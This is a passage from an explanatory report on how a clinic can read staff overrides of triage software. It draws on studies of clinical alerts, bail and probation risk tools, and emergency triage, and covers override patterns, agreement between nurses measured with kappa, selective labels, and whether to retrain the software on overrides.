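| Missing information | Reasons mention absent or outdated facts. Overrides cluster around one site or data source, at any score | Correct the inputs and score the case again |
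| Wrong cut-off | Overrides crowd into the scores next to the cut-off, and most go in one direction | Count the urgent cases in that score band |
| Policy dispute | Most staff in one role or at one site reject the same recommendation, whatever the score or version | Ask them why, and look for a recent rule change |
| Reviewer's mistake | One person or shift departs from colleagues who handle similar cases | Have colleagues judge the same cases without seeing the first decision |

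These patterns are only clues, because different causes can look alike in a log. Rubins and colleagues describe an alert that asked doctors to assign each patient to a "primary team". It appeared for every patient at one hospital that was too small to use primary teams. In the log, this might have looked like staff ignoring a rule. Managers turned the alert off at that hospital.

A pattern may also have several causes at once. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no recent change to it. Sorting the log by date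 and site showed where to look, but the log couldn't explain the rise. The team learned from interviews that Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and that bedside nurses at the site, many of them new, thought the alert was a matter for infection-control staff. The team recommended sending it only to infection-control staff.

For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends reading clusters of overrides alongside software updates and protocol changes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses a similar problem with AI models that grade the output of clinical software. If clinicians increasingly disagree with such a model, its behaviour may have drifted, or the clinical system or the mix of patients may have changed.

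The clinic can narrow this down by running the same set of old messages through the software every month. If the results change, the software has changed. If they stay the same while overrides rise, the clinic should look at its patients, records and staff. Software built on a language model may need several runs, because it can give different answers to the same input. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), Kim, Kung and colleagues ran an AI triage agent five times on each of 100 readings from patients' home devices, and all five answers matched for only 83.

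Small groups are also misleading. Splitting the clinic's 474 monthly overrides by four message types, five reviewers and three score bands makes 60 groups with about eight overrides each. At the usual 5% significance level, about three groups would look unusual even if nothing were wrong. The clinic should treat an unusual group as a possible fault and test it on the next month's log.

### Overrides by score band

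The clinic's software flags messages that score 0.15 or more. Suppose nurses judge all 800 flagged messages correctly, and the clinic sorts their 440 downgrades by score.

| Score | Flagged messages | Downgraded | Share downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.29 | 320 | 256 | 80% |
| 0.30 to 0.59 | 280 | 154 | 55% |
| 0.60 and above | 200 | 30 | 15% |

Downgrades become rarer as the score rises, as they should if the software ranks messages well. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, any message with more than a 5% chance of being urgent should get priority. Nurses reject four out of five flags in the lowest band, but the remaining one in five is still well above that limit. Raising the cut-off to 0.30 would remove the flags from 64 urgent messages. The cut-off would be too low only if nurses rejected more than 95% of the flags just above it.

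Upgrades just below the cut-off can show the opposite fault. The lower cut-off considered earlier would add 300 flags, 16 of them (5.3%) for urgent messages, so the change would be barely worthwhile at those costs.

The 30 downgrades in the top band deserve the closest reading because the software was wrong despite its high confidence. If 20 of them were requests to update an "emergency contact", the model has probably learned to react to the word "emergency", and no sensible cut-off would fix that. If all they share is an outdated medicines list, the clinic should repair the data feed first.

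### What override comments revealed

Aaron and colleagues carried out the main test of this kind of diagnosis, using alerts at Partners HealthCare in Boston between May 2015 and March 2017. The alerts followed written rules, so the researchers could check whether each had appeared when it should. Of 282 active rules, 120 had at least ten override comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules, 4,868 in total, and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic.

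The reviewer called a rule broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic, and improvable if the rule worked as written but ignored an important fact in the patient's chart. The reviewer found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable rules and 45 sound ones. The 75 broken or improvable rules made up 26.6% of all active rules.

One broken rule concerned patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. The alert was meant to appear if a patient's potassium was low or hadn't been measured for 90 days, but it also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning a spoiled sample, instead of a number. Fixing the rule cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Another rule, which called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, could be improved because it included people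 who used the drug only as eye drops and didn't need the test.

The 26.6% figure is a poor measure of how often the alerts were wrong, since a single bad alert was enough to make a rule "broken". It is probably lower than the true share of faulty rules, because the researchers didn't investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and a rule could be faulty without anyone mentioning it.

Aaron and colleagues then tested whether any of three computer methods could put the faulty rules at the top of a list, so that a hospital with little time could check those first.

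| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert shown | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with frustrated wording | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments picked by a trained classifier | 17 | 0.738 |
| Random order, on average | 12.5 | 0.5 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

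The word-list method is simple enough for a small organisation to copy. The researchers listed words, phrases and punctuation that seemed to express annoyance, and searched for comments containing them. They then added other signs of frustration they found in those comments, and removed entries that matched too many harmless comments. A rule's score was the share of its comments that matched, so a rule with 10 matches among 40 comments scored 0.25. One typical comment, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", came from a broken rule that overlooked the same drug as the heart-surgery alert.

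The classifier took more work than the word list because someone first had to label ten comments from each rule as worth investigating or not. The program then learned which words and word pairs distinguished the two groups. It put only one more faulty rule in the top 20 than the word list did. The hospital group abandoned the classifier and had staff read all the comments every day, with the angriest ones highlighted.

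According to the paper's abstract, ranking by "frequency of comments" did worse than random. Frequency here means the number of comments divided by how often the alert appeared. The researchers didn't test a ranking by the raw count. Over the whole list, the AUC of 0.487 is practically the same as chance. Only the top of the list was clearly worse than random, with 8 faulty rules where a random order would have put about 12.

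The frequency of comments may be a poor guide to faults because many comments have nothing to do with them. Rubins and colleagues sorted a sample of 200 comments and found that 22% gave a clinical reason for an exception, and another 10% accepted the alert or supplied the information it required. The content of the comments was more useful than their frequency.

The successful methods had advantages they might not have elsewhere. The researchers built the word list from the same hospitals' comments, and they counted a rule as faulty only if its comments had led the reviewer to a fault. Both methods depend on staff writing something meaningful, so they would find little in the Saudi hospitals, where free-text entries were rare and mostly nonsense.

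Staff comments can expose a rule that has been broken since its first day, which a check for sudden changes in the number of alerts would miss. But staff can't comment on an alert that never appears. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that missing alerts are particularly difficult to detect. The clinic has the same problem with messages that the software closes without anyone reading them.

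With about 80 comments a month, the clinic doesn't need a ranking method. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to summarise comments on eight of the center's alerts. Five experts, who didn't know who or what had written each summary, rated GPT-4's more complete than those of two physicians (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and about as clear and accurate. The experts rated the summaries but didn't use them to find faults. A summary of the most common reasons could easily leave out the one comment that identifies a broken rule, so a large hospital should still search the original comments.

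### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Overrides can also limit the harm from a fault nobody has noticed yet. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the database errors in Allegheny County to study this in real decisions. Across 11,802 reports of suspected abuse or neglect from August 2016 to December 2017, the displayed score usually matched the correct one or came close.

The tool then labelled a report "mandatory" if its score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. They sent 66% of reports with this label for investigation, and 57% of those where the label was wrong. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others.

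Findings from social workers' visits to the families also supported these choices. In the same score range, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

This is good evidence that people can compensate for a faulty score in real work, but weaker evidence that they can recognise one, because a screener who listened to the caller, read the family's history and paid little attention to the score would produce the same pattern. Screeners could also see the correct records in another system and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people who had always worked with the tool would do as well.

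The safeguard was also incomplete, since screeners still sent 57% of the wrongly labelled reports for investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a screener can have good reasons that no score includes. "Wrong" here means that the score differed from what the model would have calculated with correct data, and even a score calculated from correct data can be inaccurate for a particular family.

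The overrides apparently didn't lead anyone to the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have spotted it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. A chart of decisions by score band might have helped too. Screeners investigated around 30% of reports with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct scores were lowest. A manager who saw the 30% figure would have had good reason to check the model's inputs.

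Evidence from other settings is less reassuring. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even after 20 hours of training in AI. A fluent recommendation may be harder to resist than a bare number. If a physician accepts a wrong recommendation, the log records an agreement, so analysing overrides alone will not find the error.

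### Why no override rate is healthy in itself

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. It argues that these overrides are valuable evidence of what clinicians prefer for a particular patient. This usefully corrects the idea that every override is a failure, but an override is evidence of such a preference only if the clinician considered the advice. A doctor may also override an alert just to get back to the prescription.

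*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists other explanations for overrides, including duplicate messages and bad timing, and advises against relying on a single rate. At the Mayo Clinic, users overrode a reminder to check patients' home medicines 99% of the time. The reminder often appeared because a physician had opened the list before the pharmacist finished with it. In the kidney-disease study that tested a blood-pressure alert, 38% of overrides meant only that the doctor would repeat the measurement, not that the doctor rejected the advice.

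The downgrade rate also depends on the base rate of urgent messages. If a flu outbreak raised the urgent share of the clinic's inbox from 4% to 20%, nurses who made no mistakes would downgrade 17% of flags instead of 55%, with no change in the software.

When clinicians disagree with the system, the clinicians are sometimes wrong. Kim and colleagues compared their agent, Sentinel, with the majority view of three clinicians on 467 home readings. Sentinel assigned a more urgent level than the majority in 22.5% of cases and a less urgent one in 8.1%. Two physicians then reviewed the 17 cases where Sentinel had been at least two levels more urgent. Each physician supported the escalation in at least 88% of these cases, and after discussion they supported it in all 17.

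If clinicians had been reviewing Sentinel's output, their overrides in those 17 cases would have looked like evidence against it. But the result comes from the company that developed Sentinel, and the physicians reviewed only cases where it had been more cautious than the clinicians. The clinicians had also worked from prepared summaries, while Sentinel could search the patient's record.

### How often experts agree

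Before blaming the software when nurses override it, the clinic should find out how often its nurses would override each other. Suppose two nurses sort the same messages independently and agree on 80%. If the second nurse did the software's job, the first would change 20% of the second's decisions. A 20% override rate therefore doesn't show that the software is worse than a nurse.

Even perfect software would face some overrides. If each nurse is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

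*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.80, which gives *q* ≈ 0.89

Each nurse would then wrongly override flawless software on about 11% of messages. If the nurses tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than their agreement suggests, and the rate is higher. These minimum rates apply to nurses who judge messages without seeing the software's answer. Nurses who see the answer first may accept it more often, so the live override rate can be lower even if the software is no better.

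Raw agreement can also be misleading when most messages are routine. Two nurses who each marked 10% of messages as urgent at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose the two nurses sort 100 messages about symptoms.

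| | Nurse B: urgent | Nurse B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: urgent | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Nurse A: not urgent | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 messages, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would choose "urgent" for 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of messages and "not urgent" for 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80.

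The same nurses might also agree on 80 of 100 flagged messages, where urgent ones are far more common. If each nurse marked half of them urgent, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. The clinic should therefore report kappa with the table it was calculated from, and compare kappas only between similar sets of messages.

Trained triage nurses often disagree too. In *The effectiveness of the South African Triage Toll use*, a study of a hospital in Botswana, nurses matched an expert panel in 64% of cases, with a kappa of 0.4. Agreement was worst in the "very urgent" category, where kappa was 0.2. Studies of scales with several levels often use a weighted kappa, which counts disagreements between neighbouring levels as less serious than those between distant levels. In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, a Saudi study of ten nurses, weighting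 raised kappa from 0.63 to 0.77. A clinic comparing its software with such a figure needs to use the same version of kappa.

Some disagreements are only about how serious a case must be before someone acts. Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025), in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses’ thresholds*, played 15 recorded emergency calls to 21 nurses in Venice. They estimated how serious each nurse thought a call was, and how serious it had to be before she would send an ambulance with its siren on. One nurse's kappa with the reference experts was only 0.35, but it rose to 0.73 after the researchers adjusted for her high threshold. She judged the calls much as the experts did, so she needed to change her threshold more than her clinical judgement.

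After this adjustment, the average kappa was 0.61 with the experts and 0.47 between colleagues. Both figures may be too high, because the method starts from the experts' ratings when it estimates what each nurse thought. All the nurses agreed with the experts on four calls that the experts had rated near the ends of the scale, but only 29% agreed on one just below the cut-off. Even good staff with good software can therefore be expected to override near a cut-off, so overrides far from it are better evidence of a fault.

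Measuring how often the clinic's nurses agree would take little extra work, because the clinic already records a first judgement on every symptom message. Each month, a second nurse could judge a random 50 of these messages without seeing the flag or the first nurse's decision. At three minutes each, that takes two and a half of the five spare hours. After two months the clinic would have 100 pairs of judgements, enough to estimate an agreement rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points. It should then compare the software with each nurse on the same 100 messages. If the software agrees with the nurses about as often as they agree with each other, the clinic should look first at the messages on which the nurses disagreed, because its protocol may be unclear about what counts as urgent.

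## Testing whether the overrides were right

To learn whether the nurses or the software were right, the clinic has to find out what was wrong with the patients, because measuring how often the two agree shows only where they differ. Suppose the clinic manages to do this for every message in one month. It finds that staff downgraded 200 of the 800 flagged messages, 10 of them wrongly, and upgraded 100 other messages, 15 of which were truly urgent.

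Misses fall from 40 to 35, because staff move 15 urgent messages up the queue and 10 other urgent messages down. False alarms fall from 440 to 335, because staff remove 190 and add 85. Staff change only 300 of the 10,000 outputs (3%), but this cuts false alarms by almost a quarter and misses by an eighth.

Counting right and wrong overrides would mislead the clinic about which ones helped. Staff were right in 95% of their downgrades and only 15% of their upgrades. But if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier examples, the downgrades had no net benefit, because the 10 misses they caused were as bad as the 190 false alarms they removed. The upgrades did have a net benefit, because they added 85 false alarms but prevented 15 misses, which are as bad as 285 false alarms. With this weighting, upgrading a group of messages helps if more than 5% of them are urgent, and downgrading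 helps only if fewer than 5% are.

| | Software alone | After the 300 overrides | After 300 worse overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages among 200 downgrades | – | 10 | 20 |
| Urgent messages among 100 upgrades | – | 15 | 5 |
| Misses | 40 | 35 | 55 |
| False alarms | 440 | 335 | 355 |
| Total cost, counted in false alarms | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

In the last column, staff make the same number of overrides in each direction but choose the messages less well, and patients would have been better off without the overrides. The override rate is 3% in both cases, so the clinic can't tell them apart without knowing the outcomes.

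### Outcomes that nobody observes

Records often include the true outcome only for cases handled in a certain way, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. For example, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have come to court if released. He might not have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score, because the judge may have jailed him for a reason the score leaves out.

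When a nurse at the clinic upgrades a message, she calls the patient and soon finds out what is wrong. When she downgrades one, it may wait for days, and if the patient goes to a hospital elsewhere, the clinic may never hear about it. Wrong downgrades are therefore easier to miss than wrong upgrades.

An override can also change the patient's outcome. After the nurse upgraded the message about dizziness, a doctor stopped the patient's second blood-pressure tablet. Someone who saw only that the patient soon felt better might conclude that the message had never been urgent. The clinic should judge an override by the patient's condition when the message arrived, not by how the patient did after treatment.

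One remedy is for the clinic to ring some patients whose messages staff downgraded and some whose messages they upgraded, asking both groups the same questions after the same interval. Measuring agreement between nurses already takes half of the five spare hours a month. At five minutes a call, the other half would be enough for 30 calls.

Another remedy is to have a second nurse review a random sample of downgrades. The clinic's rules already require this for about one downgrade in ten, or 20 a month here. If 5% of downgrades are wrong, about a third of these monthly samples would contain no wrong ones. After six months, the clinic would have 120 checks with perhaps six errors. That fits a true error rate from about 2% to 11%, a range too wide to settle whether the downgrades are worth making at the 5% limit.

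The second nurse also shouldn't know what her colleague decided. If she receives only downgrades, she can infer the decision, so the clinic should mix in messages on which staff agreed with the software. Her review of those messages also shows where staff should have overridden the software.

The clinic can also compare staff who receive similar cases more or less at random. Suppose two nurses each receive 400 flagged messages this way. The first downgrades 140, eight of them wrongly, and the second downgrades 60, two of them wrongly. The first nurse is wrong in 5.7% of her downgrades, which looks only slightly too high. But her 80 extra downgrades produced six extra misses, an error rate of 7.5%, so on these figures she should downgrade less. With counts this small, the difference could easily be due to luck, and the comparison fails if one nurse's shifts bring sicker patients. The method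 is much more powerful with years of records and dozens of decision-makers.

### Overrides in federal supervision

American federal probation officers use a scoring tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to decide how closely to supervise people on probation or after release from prison. The tool turns 15 risk factors into a score from 0 to 18 and assigns one of four risk levels. Officers can change the level if a supervisor approves. In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues studied 259,571 people first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the level for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of those overrides raised it.

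The researchers then checked whether the original or the changed level better predicted a new arrest within two years. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a person with a new arrest had a higher level than a person without one, counting a tie as half.

| Basis for the override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of changed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
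| Other policies (persistent violence, severe mental illness, young people with long records) | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Much of the overall fall from 0.67 to 0.56 comes from the policy on sex offences, so it is a poor measure of officers' personal judgement. Under that policy, officers moved 93% of the people they overrode to the highest level. People at the same level tie, and a group with almost nothing but ties will score close to 0.5 however dangerous its members are. The discretionary overrides are a fairer test of judgement, and for those the fall was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.63.

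The AUC also can't show whether officers chose the right people to move, because it measures only how well the scores rank the overridden people against each other. If officers had found a group whose scores were all one level too low, raising everyone by one level would have been correct, but the AUC would have stayed the same because the order within the group would not have changed.

Closer supervision could also make good overrides look bad. If an officer correctly sees that someone is dangerous and prevents a crime by supervising him closely, the data show a high-risk person with no new arrest. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% whether people were grouped by their original risk level or their changed one. But both groupings contain the same people, so the overall rate had to be identical whatever effect supervision had.

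*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016) provides a better test, covering 58,524 assessments. People whose risk level was overridden were rearrested at about the same rate as others with the same original level, as one would expect if the overrides added no information. Close supervision could produce the same result, but only if it happened to offset almost exactly the extra risk that officers had seen.

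The sex-offence overrides allow a further check because officers moved about 90% or more of the people in each of three risk groups to the top level of supervision. Of those the tool had rated low, 6.5% had a new arrest within two years, compared with 16.2% of those rated low to moderate and 25.0% of those rated moderate. Differences in supervision can hardly explain a fourfold difference in arrests, so the original score contained useful information about these people, which the policy discarded. Supervision may still have lowered arrests in all three groups.

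Officers' discretionary overrides may have done poorly because they often counted the same facts twice. More than half of the reasons officers gave concerned facts that the tool had already counted, such as drug problems or criminal history. For example, an officer might raise someone's level for a drug problem that was already in the score. Supervisors had to approve every override, but that evidently didn't prevent the double-counting.

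The effect of overrides on prediction varies between studies. Cohen and colleagues cite research on 11,008 young people in Ohio in which overrides slightly weakened prediction, but the change could have been due to chance. They also cite a Canadian study in which prediction worsened even though officers lowered more risk levels than they raised, so excessive caution can't be the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues want officers to override sparingly but don't recommend a ban, partly because officers who couldn't change the risk level might manipulate the score instead.

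### The judges who did better than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to evaluate overrides despite selective labels. They studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

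A strict judge usually sees less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people, even if she chooses them no better. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. But the judge had jailed some of those people, so their outcomes were missing.

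The court's rota made it possible to estimate the missing outcomes. Among defendants arrested at about the same time, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so the judges received similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released should be close to the rate if that whole group were released. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100%. This gave an expected misconduct rate of 13.8% if the court had released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% if it had released every defendant.

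They repeated this at different score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's results at every judge's release rate. The estimates depend on extending the line correctly, but other ways of drawing it gave similar results. Without the line, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the jailed defendants are all assumed to have behaved well or all to have misbehaved if released.

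With the line, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues reported the same shares in the version they published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of judges appeared to do worse than a random draw, but that estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

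The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, and a judge whose overrides do harm on balance may still have made many good ones. The comparison with a random draw also needs care. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from the judges' 15.9% to 14.7%. But the judges released only 83% of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 defendants missed a court date or were arrested again. Releasing everyone would have raised that to nearly 15, while freeing 17 more people in every 100 before trial.

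The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and they weren't more experienced or more likely to have a law degree. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but no other characteristic was clearly related to performance. This grouping is rough because the researchers couldn't grade individual judges reliably. They counted a judge as "high-skill" if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group may include some judges who did worse.

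The two groups weighed the facts in the algorithm's score similarly but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though that charge did predict misconduct. They also relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

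The weaker judges also seem to have overreacted to shocking cases. After they dealt with someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no clear change. A clinic could look for the same pattern by checking whether a nurse's upgrades rise sharply after a colleague's miss becomes known.

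Whether overrides help depends on the tool as well as on the people using it, so these results don't show that algorithms generally judge better than people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Ben-Michael and colleagues on another bail tool, whose recommendations produced more classification errors than judges made on their own. The study was a randomised trial with 1,891 cases, and showing judges the recommendations did not significantly change their error rates.

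### Emergency nurses

Nurses who changed computer-generated triage scores seem to have done better than the probation officers or most of the judges. Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 229,744 patients at a hospital emergency department. A computer proposed a level for each patient on the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Nurses changed the level for 8.5% of patients, mostly to a more urgent one.

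The researchers sorted the 19,566 patients whose level had changed, once by the computer's level and once by the nurse's, and counted deaths, requests for intensive care and hospital admissions at each level. These outcomes were at least as common in the nurses' urgent levels, 1 and 2, as in the computer's. They were less common in the nurses' levels 4 and 5, so the nurses left fewer seriously ill patients among those who could wait.

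But the triage level can influence these outcomes. A doctor who sees a level 2 may be more inclined to admit the patient, which would make the nurse's upgrade look right. The upgrade could also look unnecessary because faster treatment prevented a death. The first effect may have made the nurses' overrides look more accurate than they were, so the study would be more convincing if doctors who couldn't see either level had judged how ill each patient was on arrival.

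One plausible reason for the difference is the information each group had. A triage nurse can see that a patient is pale or struggling to breathe, while the computer has only the data somebody has entered. The bail judges had much less chance to learn something that wasn't in the algorithm's data, because they usually decided from a written report before they spoke to the defendant, and the video hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. Nurses may also find out within hours whether they were right, while a probation officer may wait two years.

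By contrast, a comparison at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, seems to favor a machine-learning model over nurses. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked 574 nurses at six hospitals to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. The model also identified 70.8% of the patients who were later admitted, compared with 64.8% for the nurses.

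According to Digital Health Insights' *AI outperforms nurses at predicting ER admissions in Mount Sinai study* (2025), the model's predictions ran offline and influenced no decisions about patients, so the study didn't test overrides. The model's inputs included the triage notes and the severity level a nurse had assigned, so its result depended partly on nurses' judgement. Admission is also different from urgency, because a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same day.

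The nurses' forecasts were only a percentage point or two more accurate than predicting that nobody would be admitted. The reported error rates imply that hospitals admitted about one patient in five, so that prediction would have been right about 80% of the time. It would be useless for planning beds, though, while the nurses identified almost two-thirds of admissions.

When Nover and colleagues added the nurse's answer to the model's as a vote, accuracy didn't improve. It was 86.2% with the nurses and 86.7% without them, at a different cut-off from the one used in the main comparison. But a yes-or-no vote gives a guess the same weight as a firm conviction. The researchers cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were highly confident that a patient would be admitted. That finding supports letting nurses overrule a tool when they are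 sure.

Nurses may also forecast differently when they know researchers are checking. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using 134,891 past visits to an Ontario emergency department where nurses had recorded their forecasts during triage. The clinic can likewise use the first judgements its nurses already record on symptom messages.

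### Aims that the score leaves out

All these tests assume that the person and the software had the same goal. But a sentencing judge may consider what punishment the crime deserves and whether it will deter others, as well as the risk of reoffending. If she shows mercy to a sick defendant and he later reoffends, a test based only on reoffending will count her decision as a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

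Bail suits this kind of research partly because the law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have pursued other aims, so the researchers repeated the test in several ways. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in each group.

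They also tested whether judges were sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, and these tended to be the more accurate judges. A trade-off with fairness therefore doesn't explain the less accurate judges' errors.

The federal supervision data are harder to interpret, because officers sometimes overrode the risk level for reasons other than the risk of a new crime. About 9% of the explained discretionary overrides mentioned that the person was on location monitoring, which means more work for the officer whatever that risk is. Rearrest data can't show whether such an override was right. But recording extra work as higher risk makes the risk level less useful to everyone else, so it would be better to record workload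 separately.

A nurse might also move up a message for reasons other than urgency, such as to comfort a recently widowed patient who is frightened by a harmless symptom. If nurses chose to make 20 of the clinic's 85 false upgrades out of kindness, those upgrades would still have delayed other patients, but they wouldn't be errors in judging urgency. The clinic should decide which of these reasons it accepts and add a code for them to the override list, because otherwise staff could later excuse any mistake as compassion.

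The clinic should also check who benefits from overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges departed from a risk tool's advice partly because of defendants' age, job and marital status, and gave more lenient sentences as a result. But black defendants received longer sentences than the other facts explained. Overrides made out of mercy and out of prejudice can look similar in a log, and only a comparison across many patients or defendants will show the difference. If nurses make compassionate exceptions mainly for patients who write fluently, the clinic needs a clearer rule.

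### Retraining the system on overrides

When a person overrides the software, she marks its answer as wrong and supplies another, which the software could learn from. Whether it should learn from the override depends on why she disagreed and whether she was right.

Overrides are most useful for retraining when they correct a repeated mistake and the evidence is in the software's input. If nurses keep downgrading requests to update an "emergency contact", a model trained on the message text can learn to stop flagging them. But if a nurse upgrades a message because the patient sounded confused on the telephone, the reason isn't in the message, and a model trained on that override may link the urgency to something irrelevant, such as the patient's age. The clinic should either add the new fact to the model's input or leave the case out of the training data.

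The bail study indirectly tests what happens when software copies people. Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the better judges' release decisions and another to imitate the weaker judges'. Both models used only facts available to the original algorithm. They performed almost identically and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

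Imitating the judges with a model therefore removed the best judges' advantage, which probably came from information the model didn't have. It also removed much of the weaker judges' inconsistency. Misconduct under the weaker judges was 3.5 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, but their predictable use of the shared facts accounted for only about 0.7 points of the gap. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar result from New York research by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did.

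A model can be better than the people it copies when their mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to average out, but it will learn the mistakes that most of them share. For example, if most nurses underrate short messages from patients writing in a second language, retraining will teach the software to underrate them too. The software will then flag fewer of those messages, and nurses will have fewer chances to notice the problem.

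The clinic's figures show why agreement between staff and software isn't a good measure of success. Suppose the clinic retrains the software on the month's final decisions, and the new version reproduces them perfectly. If the same messages arrived again, overrides would fall from 300 to zero, but the software would still miss 35 urgent messages and raise 335 false alarms. Ten of those misses would be messages that the old version correctly flagged as urgent and a nurse then downgraded.

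The other 25 are urgent messages that both the software and the staff missed. They would enter the training data as routine, just as attacks that analysts miss can enter AACT's training data as harmless. The clinic should not treat an unopened message as evidence that the patient was well.

The software's advice also affects the decisions that later become training data. Albright raises the risk that fear of blame will make staff follow bad advice. If it does, software trained on their decisions will learn from its own earlier recommendations, recorded as nurses' decisions.

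It is safer to use overrides to find messages worth checking, and then train on the checked answers. If a second clinician correctly judged all 300 overrides without knowing what the software or the first nurse had decided, she would find the 10 wrong downgrades and 85 false upgrades. At three minutes each, this would take 15 hours, so the clinic would have to find extra time for a month or spread the work over several months. The training data should also include random messages on which staff and software agreed, and some that nobody opened, because overrides alone would overrepresent unusual cases.

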